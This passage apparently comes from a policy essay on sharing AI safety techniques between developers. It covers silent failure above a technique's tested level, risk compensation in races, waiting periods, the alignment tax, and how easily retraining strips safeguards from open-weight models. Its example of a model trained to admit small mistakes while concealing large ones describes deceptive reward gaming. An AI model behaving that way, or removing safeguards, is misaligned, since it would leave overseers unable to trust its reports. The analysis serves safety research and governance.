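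Moving the monitor to neutral premises also doesn't remove its blind spots or the body's dependence on the solving developer for replacements. The body should therefore test the model itself and run at least one unrelated model beside it, even a weaker one. This seems to be the best arrangement available while several developers have models of roughly similar ability. If the solving developer gets far enough ahead, the body can still control who receives the alarms, but it will have no good way to tell what the monitor failed to report.

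## Giving a technique to a developer who will exceed its tested level

A developer that lends out its model as a monitor stays involved and may notice when the model falls behind those it monitors, but one that explains a safety technique to another developer may hear nothing more about it. Suppose the technique has been tested on models up to some level of capability, and the adopter uses it successfully at that level, then trains a much stronger model and keeps using the technique.

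The technique may still work on the stronger model, because its actual limit can be higher than its validated level. It may also fail visibly, in which case the model misbehaves in tests or daily work and the adopter notices. Or it may fail silently, in which case the adopter's measurements look as good as before.

For example, a technique might reward a model for admitting its mistakes. When a stronger model makes mistakes that graders can't find themselves, training may teach it to admit small mistakes and conceal large ones. The developer still sees many admissions and concludes that the model is honest.

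Silent failure is the worst outcome because the developer, unaware that the technique has failed, gives the new model more access, moves its safety staff to other work and perhaps lets the model help build its successor. If the failure were visible, the developer could keep the model in a sandbox, return to the old one or ask for help. The tests that came with the technique may not reveal the failure, since nobody has validated them above the technique's tested level either.

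Suppose the technique has a 60% chance of working on the stronger model, a 20% chance of failing visibly and a 20% chance of failing silently. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% if it works, 7% if it fails visibly and 40% if it fails silently. The total risk of a catastrophe is then 0.6% + 1.4% + 8%, or 10%, and silent failure accounts for four fifths of it.

### How added safety can encourage risk

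Dario Amodei has long hoped that sharing safety methods would make the whole industry safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt the methods that Anthropic publishes. The benefit depends on those companies otherwise behaving much as before, but a developer with a better safety technique may decide that it is now safe to build a more powerful model.

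Economists call this risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* gives the examples of seat belts and bicycle helmets, whose users take somewhat more risk but usually keep part of the benefit. Competition can make the effect stronger. The web app is based on a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and others, in which companies choose between safer systems and more capable ones. When a breakthrough that everyone learns about makes every level of performance safer, the companies move to higher performance to beat one another, which can cancel the entire safety gain.

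A safety technique can't lead companies to take more risk if they are already building the most capable systems they can. It therefore helps most reliably when its users are reckless. Modeling Cooperation adds that the technique can produce a net rise in risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice.

A net rise appears more readily in a related model of two rival states, from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). Each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. Winning does a state no harm, losing harms it by an amount that reflects the enmity between the states, and a disaster harms both more than losing would. Knowledge grows over time, so waiting makes deployment safer but gives the rival a chance to win.

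In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above about 20%, the leader can hold back too, and if the other state catches up, both use the safer version. So a technique that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% can make a disaster more likely over the whole race, but cutting it to almost nothing still helps. With high enmity, the states keep deploying their most powerful versions at higher risk, so a safety improvement is more likely to help.

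The sharp thresholds are probably due in part to the model's simplicity, since the states choose among only a few versions and a small change can alter which one they choose. The results also describe the safest way the game can go, and the game is a contest between states over weapons. Even so, Stafford and colleagues conclude that it is sometimes better to wait to share safety research until it reduces the risk substantially, a practical conclusion that also applies to companies.

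Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make the cost of scaling more explicit. In their model, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A × Xᵅ / pᶿ,

where A is how productive safety work is, X is the computing power spent on it, α is how well safety scales with that spending, p is the system's performance and θ is how fast safety gets harder as performance rises. A technique that doubles A doubles the odds of avoiding disaster. If θ is 1 and spending on safety stays the same, doubling performance cancels the gain. If θ is 2, a 41% rise in performance is enough.

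Developers in this model also act on their beliefs about A, and one that thinks safety is cheap sees less need to spend on it. An adopter underestimates the cost of safety if it assumes a technique works as well above its tested level as below it.

It is hard to say how much of a safety gain racing developers would cancel by speeding up, but Gan (2026) estimates it for one case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. At full speed the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the chance would fall to 63%. But the laboratories would raise the share of their computing power that goes into capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would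 fall only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, faster development cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

On these figures, sharing safety techniques is still clearly worthwhile. But Gan assumes that safety knowledge keeps protecting every later, stronger model. A technique that stops working at some capability level would lose more of its value when developers speed up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. Two firms develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, and if either goes above the threshold, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. Faster safety progress makes the firms more willing to hold back, because a firm that stays at the threshold can still advance as the threshold rises. If the danger above the threshold is constant, both firms do better by staying at it together than by racing past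 it together when

yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × a.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed, and a is how fast profits grow when both firms race. If a is 20% a year and g is 0.5, the risk has to exceed 10% a year before restraint is worthwhile. If g is 0.9, the risk only has to exceed 2%. Even then, the firms may not hold back, since each may expect the other to race.

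Unlike faster progress, however, a single gift raises the threshold only once, and the firms can then race up to the new one. If the technique covers six more months of development at top speed, and the threshold otherwise rises at half that speed, the firms use up the extra room in a year. That year of safe progress is valuable, but afterward they face the same choice as before. A developer that keeps supplying improved techniques does more to change its rivals' incentives than one that publishes a single technique.

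### When the gift lowers expected risk

Whether to give a technique to a particular adopter depends largely on how likely the gift is to make that adopter scale, meaning train a model beyond the tested level. Suppose the adopter would otherwise stay at that level. Its risk of causing a catastrophe there is 5% without the technique and 1% with it. If it scales, the risk with the technique is 10%. Let q be the chance that the gift causes the scaling. The gift lowers the expected risk if

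(1 − q) × 1% + q × 10% < 5%.

The left side is 1% + 9% × q, so q has to be below 4/9, or about 44%. The limit depends heavily on the risk after scaling, which nobody has measured.

| Risk with the technique after scaling | The gift lowers expected risk if q is below |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 100% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 8% |

Better tests can raise this limit even if the technique stays the same. Suppose that, in the earlier breakdown of the 10%, new tests make half the silent failures visible. The chances of silent and visible failure become 10% and 30%, and the total risk falls to 0.6% + 2.1% + 4%, or 6.7%. Giving the technique is then worthwhile as long as q is below about 70%. A developer with little time to help an adopter may therefore do more good by preparing tests for stronger models than by slightly improving the technique at the level it already covers.

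The adopter's position in the race gives some indication of q. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. The game was simplified, but the result suggests that an adopter struggling to catch up is more likely to use added safety to move faster than one with a secure market position.

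#### An adopter who would have scaled anyway

Many developers will train a stronger model whether or not they are given the technique. For them, the relevant comparison is between scaling with a weakened technique and scaling without it. If the risk at the higher level is 20% without the technique and 10% with it, giving them the technique halves the risk, even though they are using it beyond its tested level.

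A developer usually won't know whether an adopter would have scaled anyway. Suppose the adopter is certain to scale once it has the technique. With these numbers, sharing the technique still lowers the expected risk if there was more than a one-in-three chance that the adopter would have scaled without it. At exactly one in three, the risk without sharing is ⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 5% = 10%, the same as the risk with sharing.

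So a technique that improves only safety may do more good if given to a reckless developer than to a moderately careful one, who might go further because of it. Karnofsky's advice to share selectively with cautious developers doesn't conflict with this, because it concerned information that also makes models more capable.

A weakened technique can be worse than none if the adopter trusts it too much. An adopter that would otherwise have kept its new model in a sandbox might decide that the technique makes the sandbox unnecessary. If that raised the risk to 25%, sharing the technique would harm even an adopter that was always going to scale. The technique's developer can make this less likely by explaining the limits of its evidence.

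### Conditions that could travel with the offer

Stating a limit takes almost no effort and helps a developer that wants to be careful. But it doesn't restrain a careless one, and whoever controls a limit can rewrite it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes how this can happen. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next level of safeguards, including the warning signs for it, before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 at that lower level without having published the detailed warning signs. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original promise and that its current policy did define the capability thresholds. Both accounts may be accurate, and together they are a good reason to have someone other than the developer control the limit.

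Retesting at each new level protects better against silent failure if the adopter does it early enough. A test just before public release comes too late if employees have already used the model for months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The adopter should therefore have to report a new model as soon as training ends, and retest the technique before giving the model wide internal access.

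Somebody also has to judge the results. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports mandatory risk assessments and tests but doubts that they would have much force, because a company that wanted to could probably follow the wording of the rules without serving their purpose. A contract could reduce this problem by naming the tests, the pass mark and an outside tester beforehand, though the tester would need some freedom to add tests for unforeseen abilities.

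The developer can also threaten to stop sending new versions, staff and tests, though it can't take back an explanation. But withdrawing this support does the most harm after the adopter has scaled, when it most needs help. In the example, ending the protection altogether would raise that adopter's risk from 10% to 20%. An adopter that understands this won't take the threat very seriously.

A threat to withhold something other than safety help would be more believable. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain in which the leader of a technology race keeps sharing some of its discoveries while its rival gives up the most dangerous line of research. They find that paying the rival to stay out may not work, because the rival could take a single payment and resume racing, and would expect regular payments to end once the leader was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge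 keeps the rival close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to honour the deal.

Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states get help with civilian nuclear energy in return for not pursuing weapons. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons and only 9 have, although alliances and other factors also contributed to this restraint. Some critics think the civilian help has spread weapons technology. An AI version would carry a similar risk, since the reward would probably be capable models or computing power. Jensen and colleagues found that giving cheaper computing power to a developer only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often makes everyone less safe. The bargain would also be an agreement between competitors about what to build, which carries legal risks.

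The most direct condition is a pause, in which the adopter agrees not to go beyond the validated level until somebody has shown that the technique, or a replacement, works there. The adopter gives up more under this condition than under any other, and the pause does much less good if other companies carry on. In Gan's scenario, when one of three laboratories slows almost to a stop, the others slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Holding all three to the first laboratory's pace would lower it to 6%, and the partial slowdown achieves 27% of that reduction.

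### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes a milder rule for every frontier developer. He suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without people understanding or taking part.

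The rule wouldn't keep an adopter below a technique's validated level, because the adopter could still train the stronger model and sell it. But it would give the adopter two or three months to retest the technique before the new model influenced the next one. A silent failure caught in that time would affect one generation of models instead of two. Sixty days would be tight for a thorough study, since Apollo has four months to examine its four claims about OpenAI's models.

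Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The exemption is sensible but will be hard to police, because work that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it a better product.

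Critics who want a bigger slowdown think the wait is far too short. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, calls the idea promising but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improved model, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is still 47% under the best common rule that delays the end of the dangerous period by no more than 12 months.

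Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

These objections are strong if the purpose of waiting is to delay dangerous capabilities, but weaker if it is to check a technique before relying on it further. Lifland's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Yet the postponement let Anthropic move people to security work, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. How much a wait achieves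 depends largely on whether the developer already has tests and people to run them.

Ending the wait only when the model passed its tests would address the adopter's problem better than a fixed number of days. But someone would have to decide what counts as passing, and Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. With a fixed wait, a regulator mainly has to check dates and records of use, although it would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

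Others object to giving a regulator this power at all. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in reactions collected by Freedom Bunker that an official who can stop AI development becomes a single point of failure, and that the biggest companies would write the rules to keep others out. Whether the rules would shut out small companies depends partly on how they are written, since a wait that applies only to frontier models wouldn't affect a small company until it built one. The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer, because an agency that can lengthen the wait can also do so for bad reasons. Without an agency, though, each company would set and rewrite its own limits.

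An American law also wouldn't bind a Chinese developer that had learned the same technique. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Freedom Bunker, he says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By Lifland's estimates, the proposed wait would use up three and a half to five months of that, so the United States could probably wait alone without losing its lead. A wait long enough to satisfy the proposal's critics would need China's agreement.

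## Unwilling developers and models with public weights

Conditions on sharing a technique apply only to developers that accept the technique, and a waiting period applies only to those whose governments impose one. Other developers can carry on as before, which is usually cheaper, so how widely a solution spreads depends a good deal on its cost.

### The alignment tax

Carlsmith divides the alignment tax, the burden of making a system safe, into a tax on creating the system and a tax on using it. Six extra months of training is a tax on creation, and a developer with a long lead may be able to accept the delay. A safeguard that makes a model a thousand times slower is a tax on use, and it destroys much of the model's value even if training was cheap.

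Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, either by persuading them individually or by having them all pay together so that none falls behind, though such an arrangement may conflict with competition law. The other is to reduce it, by making existing AI methods easier to align or by further developing methods that are already easy to align. Suppose a technique costs 10% of a developer's revenue and the developer will give up only 3%. Customers, subsidies or a law might get it to pay the other 7%, or researchers might reduce the cost to 3%.

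Some researchers argue that the alignment tax can be negative, meaning alignment makes a model more useful. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models both better behaved and more useful as products. Even a developer that cared nothing about safety would have to adopt such a technique to keep its customers.

Critics reply that an unwilling developer could adopt only the profitable part of alignment training by telling its raters to reward helpful answers without penalizing harmful ones. The resulting model would probably be at least as useful to customers, many of whom complain about refusals. An alignment technique that improves a model by 5% also puts a developer at a disadvantage if the same money spent elsewhere would have improved it by 8%. Even if alignment research makes AI more useful on average, the quickest way to build a very powerful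 system may still be unsafe.

The tax is probably negative for fixing faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting their files. It is much less likely to be negative for protection against rare disasters, because customers can't tell a model that has this protection from one that doesn't.

Some remedies require little extra training and reduce capabilities only slightly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned of two possible actions in 45% of test questions. When about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, the rate fell to 9%. On questions that the documents had not been written to match, it fell from 40% to 6%. Adding the documents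 only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. The models' average score across seven capability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

In these questions, a small model chooses between two described actions, which is weaker evidence than watching an agent at work. Losing four points could also matter to a company whose rivals are only two points behind. Still, a developer might accept a loss of roughly this size to adopt a safety measure, even without caring much about the danger.

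### Four reasons to refuse

A developer may refuse to adopt a control technique because it doesn't believe in the risk. Evidence could change its mind, especially evidence from its own models, so the developer that solved the problem might do better to offer a free audit than the technique. The audit may not be enough, because a developer that sees misalignment as an ordinary software problem will treat each fault the audit finds as another bug to fix. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better information can make even a very incautious developer more careful.

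If a developer won't adopt a control technique because it costs too much, the developer that solved the control problem can make the technique cheaper or help pay for it. Large customers can also refuse to buy models that lack it. Refusal over cost is the easiest kind to overcome because the unwilling developer doesn't object to safety itself.

A developer may also distrust the giver. A Chinese company might suspect that an American gift contains a hidden weakness, and a small company might suspect that a large one is using safety to shut it out of the market. A suspicious developer can read a published method, search the training data and try both on a small model of its own, but it can't reliably search a finished model for a hidden loyalty. Results from an independent group would also help. Tice and colleagues published their data, models and tests, so even a developer that distrusts every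 large AI company can check their work.

Finally, a developer may want to build something harmful. Carlsmith imagines a doomsday cult that builds an AI called ChaosGPT to destroy the world. The system does what the cult intends, so a better alignment technique would, if anything, make it more dependable. A dictator who puts an AI general in charge of the army has a strong reason to want it to obey, and might adopt the technique eagerly. As with any aligned model that is misused, protection has to come from other people, who can keep powerful models and computing power away from such developers or defend against what they build.

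#### What a developer loses when others are harmed

Carlsmith points out that nearly every actor, including a dictator, has a reason to avoid losing control of its AI, since an AI that has escaped control no longer serves anyone's plans. He makes an exception for someone who wants AI to be as powerful as possible and doesn't care what it values. Even then, he notes, that AI might care about the values of its own successors and build them more cautiously than its makers built it.

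A company can have some reason to be careful, but not enough. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $20 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The safeguard saves the world $100 million a year on average. But if the company is worth $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it only $10 million a year on average, and the company will decline to buy it. Making the company legally liable for all the damage wouldn't change its decision, because it can't pay out more than it has. Requiring it to buy insurance for the full amount might, since the insurer would charge for the risk.

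A company's interests are closer to the public's when an accident would kill everyone, including the company's owners. They still differ, because the owners would collect the profits if no accident happened, and most of the people at risk would not.

### Five developers, two of whom refuse

Suppose five developers are each building powerful AI, each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one catastrophe is enough. The chance that at least one of them causes it is

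1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Three of them then adopt a method that cuts their own risk to 1%, without taking bigger risks in return. The chance becomes

1 − 0.99³ × 0.95² ≈ 12%.

The two developers that refused would produce a risk of almost 10% by themselves, so they account for most of the remaining risk. The table compares some ways of lowering it further.

| What changes | Overall risk |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing: three have the method, two stay at 5% | 12.4% |
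| The method becomes perfect for the three that use it | 9.8% |
| A fourth developer adopts the method as it is | 8.7% |
| The two that refused take a cheap measure that halves their risk | 7.8% |
| All five adopt the method as it is | 4.9% |

Developing a mediocre measure that the unwilling developers will accept does more good than perfecting the one they have turned down. This is a strong argument for working to reduce the tax. Researchers at the developer that solved the problem may find this work less attractive, since it means making a cheaper and worse version of their own method.

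The developers that refuse are probably not typical. If each of the two has a 10% risk, an overall risk of about 21% remains after the other three adopt the method. It also matters whether the failures are independent. If all five would fail together from a common cause, the overall risk is 5% both before and after three of them adopt the method, because the other two can still cause the catastrophe.

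### What changes when the weights are public

Everyone who downloads an open-weight model decides separately whether to keep its safeguards, whereas one company makes that decision for a closed model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. People have already published thousands of models retrained specifically to remove their safeguards.

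A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take back a bad release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the old version. If a similar fault turned up in its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI couldn't withdraw the copies people had already downloaded, and they were downloading it more than three million times a month.

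Open weights also have advantages for safety. Without them, outside researchers could hardly have studied subliminal learning in Qwen and Gemma or looked for reward-seeking in Olmo. Anyone who finds a fault in an open model can also fix it and publish the fixed version, whether or not the original publisher cares.

#### How durable a safeguard can be

Developers usually add safeguards late in training, by teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and a little further training makes it reveal that knowledge again. Leaving the knowledge out of the pretraining data should work better, because anyone who wants the model to have it must then teach it.

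In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of the kind of material that had been removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added late. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text didn't weaken the protection, though it quickly ruined one of the late safeguards. This matters because many companies retrain open models for their own purposes and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it with the question.

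Rathi and Radford (2026) later improved on the filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual fragments of text instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. Removing whole documents gave a factor of only about 30. The effect grew with model size. However, these factors measure how little the model knows at release, and teaching it the subject afterwards can take far less computing power than one would expect from them.

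In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by repeatedly training the model, during pretraining, to do badly on some of the medical documents they had removed. A model of about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, about 20 times the 0.10 million it needed with filtering alone. For their smallest model, the factor was only three. Yet 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion that the billion-parameter model was pretrained on.

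In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions of other proteins, but restoring the lost ability in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, took at most about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with the right data and skills could undo the safeguard from *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip to train one model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*. That comes to $80,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, so undoing the safeguard costs roughly a thousandth as much as training the model.

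Filtering was harder to undo in larger protein models, so it may deter more people when the model is very large. At the sizes researchers have tested, the best safeguards stop careless or mildly curious people but not a competent, determined group.

Filtering also works against only some kinds of danger. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that it can keep a whole scientific field out of a model, but that it doesn't produce durable safeguards for simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. This limits its use for the control problem, because willingness to accept correction is also a tendency, and a developer can't secure it by leaving a subject such as virology out of the training data. The most durable safeguards known for open models therefore protect mainly against misuse, and do little to stop somebody from training a well-behaved model to misbehave.

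#### Faults that the publisher never fixed

An open model can also be misaligned at release, before anyone has tampered with it. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering areas such as honesty, manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. Another model scored their behavior from 1 to 5. Closed models scored 0.65 points higher on average than open ones, and the nine lowest-scoring models were all from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, whose models the study counts as open.

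The researchers tested the models as their publishers had released them, so open weights didn't cause the bad scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came seventh, passing 66.9% of the scenarios, slightly more than Grok 4.1 and clearly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro (62.4%), both closed models. The judge was a Claude model and the two highest scores went to Claude models, so the results call for some caution, although the researchers found negligible bias. But bias toward Claude models can't explain the large differences among the open models. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 passed almost as many scenarios as gpt-oss-120b, while Mistral Large 3 passed only 42.8%. Some publishers had probably put more work into their models' behavior than others.

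A technical solution can help much more with this kind of fault than with deliberate removal. Most people who use an open model don't want it to deceive them, so they have no reason to undo a repair. If the publisher adopts the solving developer's method before release, everyone who uses the model unchanged benefits. If the publisher refuses, the solving developer may be able to repair the released model. According to TechInformed, the licence of Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, allows people to modify the model and distribute the result. But users would have to choose the repaired version, and the method might not work on Kimi if it depends on its inventor's training setup.

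### How long the lag lasts

The leading open models are less capable than the leading closed ones, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in 2026 at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The 2026 estimate is based on GLM-5.2, which was released in June and matched closed models from February on short hacking tasks and a closed model from the previous November on long simulated attacks.

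The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably understates their abilities slightly. It may also understate their lag behind the newest closed models, because AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models from before the large jumps in ability in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test in July by the British institute and its American counterpart, supports this. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying. Moonshot has since released the model's weights.

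A few months is not long compared with the other delays in sharing a solution. If the solving developer takes three months to establish that its newest model is safe and another three to help an adopter, open models may already have reached the level in question, and some of the people running them will have removed the safeguards.

### Making safety the default

Developers that are indifferent to safety, rather than hostile to it, tend to use whatever is convenient, and many build on public datasets and free training software. If the standard public dataset already left out the most dangerous material and included documents like those of Tice and colleagues, these developers would get both protections by default and would have to do extra work to avoid them. The developer that solved the control problem could pay for this once, and even companies that had never responded to it would benefit.

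A default has to work on training setups that its makers have never seen, so a method that works only on particular setups can't serve as one. The evidence from Tice and colleagues comes from a single model size, and the largest developers assemble their own data. So this approach is most promising for small and medium-sized developers, including many that publish their weights.

Publishers that are willing to be a little careful can also release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues recommend giving people partial access first, so the publisher can look for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

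Safety alone won't draw users away from badly aligned models. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These price differences have little to do with the alignment tax, but because of them people will keep choosing cheap open models. Improving those models is more realistic than asking people to switch.

### What the law requires

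Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Davis Polk says New York also requires them to follow it, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks required by New York and California as identical.

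| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

None of the laws prescribes a safety technique or sets a level of safety that models must reach. The Illinois audit is the strictest requirement, and the auditor must get access to all the material reasonably needed. But according to Wilson Sonsini, the audit report has to address whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements for frameworks, so a company with a weak framework could presumably pass. The laws don't require a developer to adopt a good solution, though they make it easier to see when a developer has refused one.

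The fines are also small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois can fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and that the Illinois law gives private parties no right to sue. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with the heavier duties. If a safety technique cost that company 1% of its revenue, or $5 million a year, paying the fine would be cheaper than using the technique, even if the law required it.

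Some dangerous cases may fall outside the laws. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. New York counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, wouldn't qualify on that ground, but it might on another, because the definition also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

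Lawmakers are considering stronger duties. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license independent organisations to audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the same idea. These organisations could in principle test whether a developer's safety methods work, and the public would learn more from that than from a check of the developer's paperwork. A distrustful developer could also deal with them instead of with a competitor.

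For open models, a legal duty can do much good only if it applies before publication. A government can fine a foreign publisher that does business in the country, but it can't recall the copies. Governments have somewhat more influence over companies that run these models for others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each the weights occupy 1.4 terabytes, and few people own machines that can run it. Most users will rent access from a hosting company, and a law could require those companies to monitor what customers do with the model. Moonshot's licence already requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with the company. These measures don't restrain a criminal group or a government that runs the model on its own computers.

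### Defending against other people's systems

When nobody can persuade or compel a developer, the remaining option is to limit the damage its systems can do. A developer that has solved the control problem can help directly by using its own trusted model to find weaknesses in other people's software before a hostile system does, as the members of Project Glasswing do with Mythos.

How well this works depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Suppose a closed model reveals a large set of software flaws, and organisations repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. For most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months, which would leave between about 3% and 12.5% of the flaws unrepaired when the first open model could find them. With the newer estimate of four to seven months, between 9% and 25% would be unrepaired. Faster repair would make up for the shorter lag.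 If organisations repaired half of the remaining flaws every month, about 6% would be left after four months.

Software is a favourable case, because people can fix a flaw once and distribute the repair to everyone at almost no cost. They can't do that for every danger, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results on hacking. This kind of defence also works against open models only while they stay some months behind, and it gives little protection from an unwilling developer at the frontier, whose newest system may be the first to find the flaws.
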